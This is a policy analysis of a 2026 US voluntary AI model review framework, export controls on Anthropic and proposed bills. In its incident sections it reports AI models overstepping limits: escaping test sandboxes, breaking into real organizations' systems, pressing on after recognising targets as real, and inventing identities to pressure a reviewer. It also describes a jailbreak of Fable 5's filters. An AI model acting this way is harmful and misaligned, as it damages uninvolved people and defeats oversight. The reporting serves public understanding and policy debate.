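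Trump's objection went further than the case for voluntary review requires. An audit law could make companies let outsiders inspect their security without giving officials the power to delay a model, so the argument about losing time to China applies to it only weakly. Auditors cost money and take up engineers' time, but the companies that would have to hire them are among the richest in the industry. Trump faced criticism from his own side as well as from Democrats. Bannon told Reuters that the national security risks justified at least a basic regulatory framework.

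Some of Trump's officials were also considering a firmer arrangement. During the summer the administration circulated a draft executive order that would create a self-regulatory organization for companies that make state-of-the-art models. Such an organization is an industry body that sets rules for its own members. Two people who had seen the draft described it to The Information, which reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the order had stalled.

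### What a voluntary system needs

A company has reason to join a voluntary system if it gains something by joining, wants the same result as the government, or loses something by refusing. The gains under the June order are modest. A company learns whether its model is covered and chooses partners jointly with the government. The Congressional Research Service cites closer collaboration on security with defense and civilian agencies as another benefit. Government testers may also know about foreign hacking methods that a company has never seen. But a participant may never see its own assessment, and a company that stays out can choose its partners alone.

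The order therefore depends heavily on shared interest, which does exist. No developer wants its model to be involved in an attack on the banking system, if only because lawsuits and stricter laws would follow. But everyone benefits from safer banks, including companies that skip the review, while only companies that take part face any delay. Suppose two laboratories have similar models ready for partners on October 1. If the review fits into the time they had set aside for final checks, both can take part with little disruption. If it would add two weeks, a laboratory that refuses would reach customers two weeks before a rival that cooperates. Sacks's 30 days make the first situation more likely, but give testers a third of the time that the May draft allowed.

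The order sets no penalty for refusing review. Critics who see the framework as disguised licensing reply that the government can penalize refusal with its other powers, while those who call it safety theater consider the lack of a penalty its main defect.

The Congressional Research Service said early access could help agencies find vulnerabilities, or ways to abuse a model, before its public release. It also said coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the review was too short to reveal the risks. Only the first gap comes from making review voluntary. A mandatory system with the same hacking-only benchmark and the same 30-day review would have the other two.

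By the summer of 2026, most of the leading companies had already agreed to some government testing, so refusal did not look like the most pressing problem. But agreeing to a test is easier than acting on a bad result. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan's objection that no federal agency "has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong".

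## The charge of safety theater

Most of the criticism that the framework was too weak shared Trahan's objection that no agency could step in. Gizmodo's headline about the August 4 briefing called the framework "safety theater", critics' phrase for measures that look protective but do little to reduce danger. Gizmodo described rules that companies must follow unless "they don't feel like it". It concluded that, without clear enforcement or industry standards, the framework was "just more hand-waving".

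Chris McGuire, whose post about "secret, voluntary rules" Forlini quoted in Fortune, called the decision not to publish the text "baffling". Publishing the framework would at least have let outsiders compare a company's conduct with the terms, and making it compulsory would have let officials enforce it even if it stayed secret. Because it was both secret and voluntary, the public had to rely on the companies' goodwill and the officials' word.

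Two members of Congress had criticized the June order on the day Trump signed it. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, objected in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order* that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review". He also complained that the order created ways to discover risks but no procedures for responding to them. Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026) was milder in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, calling the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth" because it is purely voluntary. He said developers of dangerous models must share them with the government.

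Hatheway (2026) had objected on May 7, when the order was known only from a newspaper report. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, published in the online journal Tech Policy Press, Hatheway argued that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and that a review designed with the companies under review is not independent. The second complaint proved apt, since developers edited a draft of the framework in July. Hatheway also doubted that intelligence agencies are the right reviewers, so Gottheimer's remedy of making companies submit models to them would not resolve the objection. Hatheway instead proposed a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding, that would test models before and after release and publish the results.

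### Companies may decline

The critics are right that the text of the June order lets any developer stay out, but the largest developers had been taking part. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported on July 10 that the government had approved the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their wide release. According to Forlini, Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

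These reviews took place before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of the companies' willingness rather than the framework's effect. The companies may also have been afraid to refuse, because the Commerce Department had just used export controls against Anthropic. The summer's reviews also give little idea of what a developer would do when it expects a bad result or is racing a rival to market, which is when it would be most tempted to skip a review.

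Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that refusal was a more immediate problem among the firms that the White House had not briefed. The June order also does not require officials to announce who has joined or refused. Public embarrassment is an easy way to enforce a voluntary promise, but it does not work if nobody outside the government knows which companies declined.

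### No public pass mark and no stated consequence

The June order's threshold determines only which models the government examines. A developer that learned the classified threshold would know whether its model qualified for review, but not what result would satisfy the reviewers.

There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that had them could train a model to do well on them, and a foreign government could learn what American agencies worry about. Those reasons do not justify keeping the meaning of the results secret. The framework may contain a standard that outsiders have not seen, but a hospital or bank deciding whether to use a new model cannot tell whether the model did well in review, did badly or was not reviewed.

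Beyer's complaint about missing procedures also matches the order, which lets the developer decide whether to release a model even after a bad review. Hatheway contrasted AI with medicine, where drug companies must run clinical trials under federal rules.

A bad result could still have some effect. Officials could warn the makers of vulnerable software, or persuade the developer to wait. A developer that ignored a specific warning would face awkward questions if its model later did damage. But these pressures depend on officials choosing to apply them, and a developer cannot predict them from the order.

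### A test of hacking ability alone

Gottheimer wanted the government to see models that could help create new biological weapons, a danger that the order's benchmark does not measure. The Commerce Department's testing center partly fills this gap because, as Hatheway notes, it also works on biological risks, but its agreements with developers are voluntary too. Hatheway's list of neglected subjects included data privacy and the reliability of information, neither of which the order mentions.

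The order's defenders could reasonably answer that the NSA knows a great deal about hacking but has no special expertise in privacy or misinformation. A narrow test run by competent people may be more useful than a broad one whose results nobody can interpret.

However, even within hacking, the benchmark measures only whether a model can break into a computer when asked, not whether it will break into one that nobody asked it to attack. Two equally skilled models could behave very differently in that respect, and the incidents that made the safety theater charge persuasive were break-ins that nobody had requested.

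### Models that attacked outside systems

In July, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. It ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards turned off so the results would show the models' full abilities. Starting on July 8, the models found a way onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the evidence suggested that the models were looking for the solutions to the test.

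Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced on July 21 that it was responsible. In a later technical report, OpenAI wrote that a research prototype it had never intended to release was responsible for much of the activity. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

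The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had each broken into the real systems of a different organization while doing hacking exercises in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. A configuration mistake had left the environment connected to the internet. In the most serious case, the model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model published harmful software that ran on 15 real machines. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had noticed the break-in.

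Anthropic at first called these events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure of the model to behave as its developer intends. It revised that judgment on September 9, after a wider search of about 481 million records. It reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, and no others as severe, and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway, on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it usually kept going when Anthropic reran parts of the episode.

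This revision makes the incidents harder to dismiss. Engineers can close an open internet connection, but a tendency to keep going regardless is part of the model and could appear elsewhere. Anthropic considers that unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything, and says the safeguards on its released products would have provided further protection.

The British government's testers had a similar experience. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who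 refused to approve it.

AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and it urged caution in interpreting the results. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It could not be certain when the model understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the model to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. But the behavior also occurred in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed, so the mistake does not fully explain it.

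### Whether the framework could have prevented the incidents

All of these events happened before the administration finished the framework on or around August 1, so they are not evidence that it failed. But even if the framework had been in force since January, every developer had joined, and it had worked as the order and the leaks describe, it would probably have prevented few of the incidents, if any.

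OpenAI had no date for giving its research prototype to trusted partners, so the order's 30-day window would never have opened. A developer may ask earlier whether a model is covered, but it has little reason to ask about a prototype it does not plan to release. LawAI, a legal research institute, observed that OpenAI's models had harmed an uninvolved company before OpenAI had finished testing them internally.

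GPT-5.6 is a more awkward example for supporters of pre-release review. Forlini reported that officials had worked closely with OpenAI before the model's general release on July 9. Two days later, a version of it was taking part in the intrusion. The officials did not necessarily make a mistake, since they were considering a product with safeguards, and OpenAI's testers had turned some of those off in that version. But a favorable review of a public product gives little assurance about what the same model will do inside its developer's laboratory.

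Anthropic's four incidents occurred in an outside company's environment, during hacking tests of a kind Anthropic regularly runs before release. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Officials wanted near-final models, so they would not yet have received it. The review of a model closer to release might have overlapped with the developer's tests, but nothing in the order or the leaked accounts indicates that officials would supervise those tests or inspect a contractor's network.

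Anthropic's experience suggests that reviewers would have struggled to notice a model's recklessness in time to warn its developer. The company had complete access to its models, but wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. When Anthropic later simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A benchmark of hacking skill would not be designed to detect that difference.

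The British incident happened while a government body was conducting outside testing. By late July, Mythos 5 had returned from its forced withdrawal and GPT-5.6 was on general release, though AISI was testing both in configurations that were not commercially available. It is not clear that more government review would have made the incident less likely, since each additional tester must also contain the models it tests. But AISI's exercise did reveal how Mythos 5 could behave, which is the purpose of outside testing. AISI has since begun to add live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

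METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had described the underlying problem 18 months earlier. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release makes sense for products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. But a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders as soon as it exists. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals while still in training. Governments require laboratories that study dangerous pathogens to take precautions long before any product reaches the public, and METR wanted the same for the most powerful models. It recommended testing earlier in development, stronger security and monitoring inside companies, and public disclosure of how they manage these risks.

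A compulsory version of the framework would have the same weakness if it kept the same timing. Secure AI Now's May advocacy newsletter, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, pointed out that virtually every AI bill then in Congress focused on evaluating models before public release, although companies often use their most capable models internally for months beforehand. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to suspend a powerful model. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require companies to report certain serious events only when they happen outside "structured testing". OpenAI's intrusion and the incidents that Anthropic and AISI reported all happened during tests.

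Outsiders can sometimes examine internal models even when no law requires companies to allow it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study risks inside the companies. METR concluded that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without human knowledge. The companies' cooperation weakens the critics' assumption that a voluntary arrangement must be superficial. In this respect the framework's late timing is a bigger defect than its voluntary status, and officials could fix the timing without new legislation by asking for models earlier.

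After the incidents, Anthropic adopted measures that address the problem more directly than a review near release would. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it now asks outside testers to isolate hacking tests from the internet by default, confirm that each exercise has a solution, state what the model may not touch, and watch the tests as they run. It admitted that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Other developers are free to do less. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) described the framework's omission of public incident reporting as a gap that the Hugging Face breach had exposed.

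Advocates of regulation also used the breach to attack voluntary measures in general. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* said the breach should end the "illusion" that industry initiatives could replace government action. It criticized a safety alliance that Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies had just announced, not the White House framework, under which government agencies at least examine the models.

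### Early access as a defense

The administration could reply that the critics judged the order by a purpose it never had. When Trump signed it, the White House described a process for laboratories to "voluntarily share cutting-edge cyber models in order to secure critical infrastructure", PBS reported. The White House also said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). On this account, the review is meant to give defenders a head start, and it matters little that it includes no power to block a release.

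The rest of the Federal Register text supports this reading. Section 2 directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws, rank them by urgency and coordinate the distribution of fixes. In the weeks before partners receive a covered model, agencies could use it to find flaws in the software that runs their own networks, as an attacker with the same model would, and report them to the software's makers. Selected banks and utilities could then use the model to check their own systems before the public received it. This work would be useful even if officials had no say over the release.

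METR criticizes relying on pre-release tests but agrees that they can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outsiders who use a company's model. It calls such testing probably necessary but insufficient by itself. The June order was written after Mythos to address the danger of cybercrime by outsiders, and the charge of theater is overstated for that danger.

But the head start helps only if a developer submits its model and the owners of vulnerable systems install the repairs in time. The framework excludes open models, and the value of the head start depends on how much the government's testers can find in a month. It also offers little protection against accidents during a developer's own tests, the kind of incident that most alarmed the public in July. Officials can defend the framework fairly well as a cyber-defense program, but not as an answer to those accidents.

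The clearest known case of officials changing the terms of a release came in June, before the framework existed. Forlini reported that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before the two models returned to the market. Officials could insist on this because they had already used export controls to cut off customers' access to the models, a power that section 3 of the June order does not provide.

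## The charge that the framework is licensing without a law

Some critics complained that officials had too little power over AI releases, while others thought they had already taken too much. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in an article for the center after the August announcement that Trump had assumed control over the release of frontier models through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", although Congress had passed no law authorizing one. Conner concedes that no single step created such a system and bases the argument on several steps taken together. In October, Conner (2026) still described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare.

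People with different politics had reached a similar view by late June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called it a "backdoor licensing regime". A lawyer for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The National (2026) that the restrictions were a "power grab". The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in its analysis of the June order that voluntary arrangements with many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care".

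These critics spoke before the framework existed, in response to what officials had done to two companies in June. Conner's argument is based mainly on the same events.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters to stop it from helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive work.

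Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tried, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but the administration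 has not published a technical case in response.

On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to make either model available to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobeying, but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story.

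Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the government's directive to suspend access, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The nonprofit filed the memorandum in September in a lawsuit seeking records about the framework, and seems to have taken the figure from an earlier complaint by one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time the letter arrived but mentions no deadline.

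Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the letter as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

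Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in two stages. On June 26, he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organizations on a list, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

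On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

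Fable 5 returned on July 1. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before it was ready to release the model. On June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, a source told Axios. ONCD and the White House science office asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

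The limited release began on June 26 with about 20 companies. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote more mildly in its announcement that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan write that OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve individual customers. It said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

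Further tests followed at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

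OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. Altman told CNBC that day that the company had made many changes during talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### Permission, penalties and criteria

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission to do something, and the government publishes the criteria for getting permission and can punish companies that go ahead without it.

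From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 to foreign customers without a license. It could legally have served Americans, but it could not tell which customers were American.

OpenAI's position is less clear. The White House official was right about the law, since no rule prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But two weeks earlier, officials had forced its main rival, Anthropic, to take its best models off the market. OpenAI accepted terms it openly disliked, waited 13 days and then announced that it had a green light. It may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as good relations with the government, and it was already working with officials before Anthropic withdrew its models. Still, the administration's claim that the decision rested "entirely" with the company is hard to believe.

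The penalties in Lutnick's letter applied to breaking an export rule, not to skipping a review under the June order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security, connected the two at a House hearing in July. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). The clause about not following the pathway is the reporter's paraphrase, and Kessler did not promise to use those tools. But his reply is the best evidence for Conner's claim that the June action threatens every later developer, because Kessler's bureau would carry out the threat.

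Nobody outside the government has seen any criteria. Six days after the letter, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what standards he had applied, whether other available models had the same ability, and who would decide when to restore access (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "almost vibes-based" (PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026). Khan also said it amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", which proved too pessimistic, as Fable 5 was back within days and GPT-5.6 was on general release within two weeks.

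The lack of criteria makes "licensing" an imperfect description, but this doesn't help the administration, because a company can at least rely on an ordinary license. Anthropic says it worked with the government and other testers for weeks before launching Fable 5, and Lutnick's letter still arrived three days after the launch. Lutnick later lifted the controls but kept the option of restoring them.

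Anthropic's case involved both permission and penalties. OpenAI faced pressure to get permission, but no formal penalty. Both cases predate the framework, so they show how officials behaved without it but do not prove that companies taking part since August have had to wait for approval.

### The legal basis for the June letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of sensitive civilian technology. The department normally publishes its rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a license from then on. Rozenshtein explains that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House that other departments review license applications but do not necessarily review these letters, and that they had not reviewed this one.

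Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. One covers technology that military intelligence services in specified countries, such as China and Russia, might use. Lutnick's restriction applied to nearly all foreigners, including those from allied countries, and he did not explain what military intelligence use he feared. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had held the consultation and given the public notice that they said this provision requires.

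More basically, using a model over the internet may not involve an export at all. Under the "deemed exports" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country, but the person must receive the technology itself. If Anthropic gave a foreign engineer a copy of Fable 5's weights, that would probably qualify. A customer in Paris only types a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

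The department's past practice supports the doubters. It wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. There would have been little need for the bill if the law already clearly covered remote use.

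The government could answer that foreign rivals can use a model's replies to copy its abilities. In a process called distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that giving ordinary compiled software to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export under the export rules, even though a determined engineer can work out the original code from it.

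Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That argument would more easily justify restricting dangerous answers than cutting off a Canadian who wants help with a spreadsheet. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

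Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible but uncertain, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay is more skeptical. A court might have settled the question after Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on June 23 to have the directive cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the directive went beyond the export-control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, which gave Legion most of what it wanted.

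Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated with the department instead. PYMNTS, summarizing a Politico report, said industry representatives were wary of even pressing the White House for answers, in case officials imposed export controls on their companies too. If the affected companies prefer to negotiate, judges will have few chances to decide how far the power extends.

The power is also limited in practice, because export controls restrict foreigners and can stop an American release only while developers are unable to check nationality. A company that learned to check it could keep serving Americans under a letter like Lutnick's, but losing every foreign customer and employee would still hurt it badly.

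### The administration's answer

The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the White House relied on that clause when it denied having approved GPT-5.6. The clause is a weak answer to Conner, who describes what officials did, not what the order authorized.

The facts of June give the administration a better defense. A company that both the government and Anthropic trusted had reported a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a very capable hacking tool that Anthropic had just released worldwide. Sacks says officials first asked for a voluntary fix. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull the tool voluntarily. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, a few weeks of consultation would have left the tool open to attackers. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and officials eased them as Anthropic changed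 its safeguards.

Conner accepts part of this, writing for the Center for American Progress that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. But Conner objects that no statute limits the power and that nobody outside the government can check how officials use it. Anthropic similarly wrote on the night of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this action did not follow such a process.

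The administration could also say that the framework was meant to end this improvisation. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI disliked case-by-case decisions and were pressing officials in late June to turn the order into a settled process. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico that the industry wanted to avoid "a one-off license process". A framework with clear steps would have met much of this criticism. The version officials finished in August may contain such steps, but the administration did not publish it, so only the companies it briefed could judge.

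### Favoritism and retaliation

Much of Conner's concern is about who would hold the power. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, as a "trusted partner", while refusing the Democratic National Committee. Conner also imagines the president blocking one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which his family had invested, and officials secretly demanding changes to what a model will say as a condition of its release. Conner offers no evidence that any of this has happened, but the public might not find out if it did, because the June order does not require officials to name the partners or explain a refusal.

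The evidence of retaliation against Anthropic is stronger, though it does not prove that revenge was the motive in June. The company was already fighting the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label in court. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

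Less than two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which weakens the theory that they were merely punishing Anthropic. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after launch. Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix the jailbreak could explain the difference, and so could its bad relations with the administration. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can rule out either explanation.

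A company can feel this pressure without being the target of a vendetta. Bove pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that investors would worry about the government being able to turn off the company's products at will. Conner argues that OpenAI, too, must have noticed what happened to its rival.

### A statute with disclosure and court review

Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. Officials would have to disclose its use, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These conditions would apply "regardless of the authority used". Otherwise the new law would change little, because officials could still avoid its safeguards by sending a private export-control letter.

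Three proposals from 2026 would each let the government stop a model, on different terms.

The FRONTIER Act has the broadest scope. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

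The bill would require developers to disclose information about their models and to undergo audits and checks by independent verifiers, who would need licenses. The commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage.

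The AI Kill Switch Act, which deals more narrowly with emergencies, dates from the same day. Its sponsors are two House members, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model and sets fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

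Accounts of the bill differ on when the secretary could act. Lieu's office refers to a system that "can cause" catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware describes a model that causes it. The first wording would give officials much more discretion. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* noted the awkward fact that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

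The third proposal came from Anthropic. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need licenses. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

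Anthropic's draft gives companies the most protection from a repeat of June, since Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge before Fable 5 went offline. It also requires a risk to be both imminent and catastrophic. That is a stricter test than Amodei had proposed in an essay published days before Lutnick's letter, which argued that officials should be able to block a model that outside assessment found to present "unacceptable risks". The FRONTIER Act has a similarly demanding test for emergencies but would leave the decision with the commerce secretary, the official who sent the June letter. Fable 5 would not have met either test if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, though the government could at least have argued that it did if Sacks was right.

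None of the three had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors would have to introduce them again.

Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Conner had asked for hearings on the June export controls and the restricted release of GPT-5.6, and wanted the next Congress to hold them if the current one would not. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong legislation had become much more likely. But a bill limiting the president's power over AI models would need Trump's signature,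 or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

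## The exemption for open models and the position of smaller developers

According to Axios, the framework covers only closed models and explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. In the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) described an exemption for open models from American companies, including Nvidia.

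The exclusion from review affects the weeks before release, when officials could still act on what they learned. They could do much less after release, which is the period the disclaimer affects, so an argument can justify the disclaimer without justifying the exclusion.

### The case for the exemption

The White House did not comment on its reasons when the exemption leaked. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that a safety review of an open model would be "pretty toothless", because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. Anthropic added a filter for every user of Fable 5 after its release, which the developer of an open model could not do.

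This is a good reason for the disclaimer but a poor one for the exclusion. The June order's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, and removing the safeguards does not reduce that ability. Officials could use a month of early access to an open model to find flaws in critical software, as they could with a closed one. The month would be more valuable for an open model because nobody can recall its weights after release.

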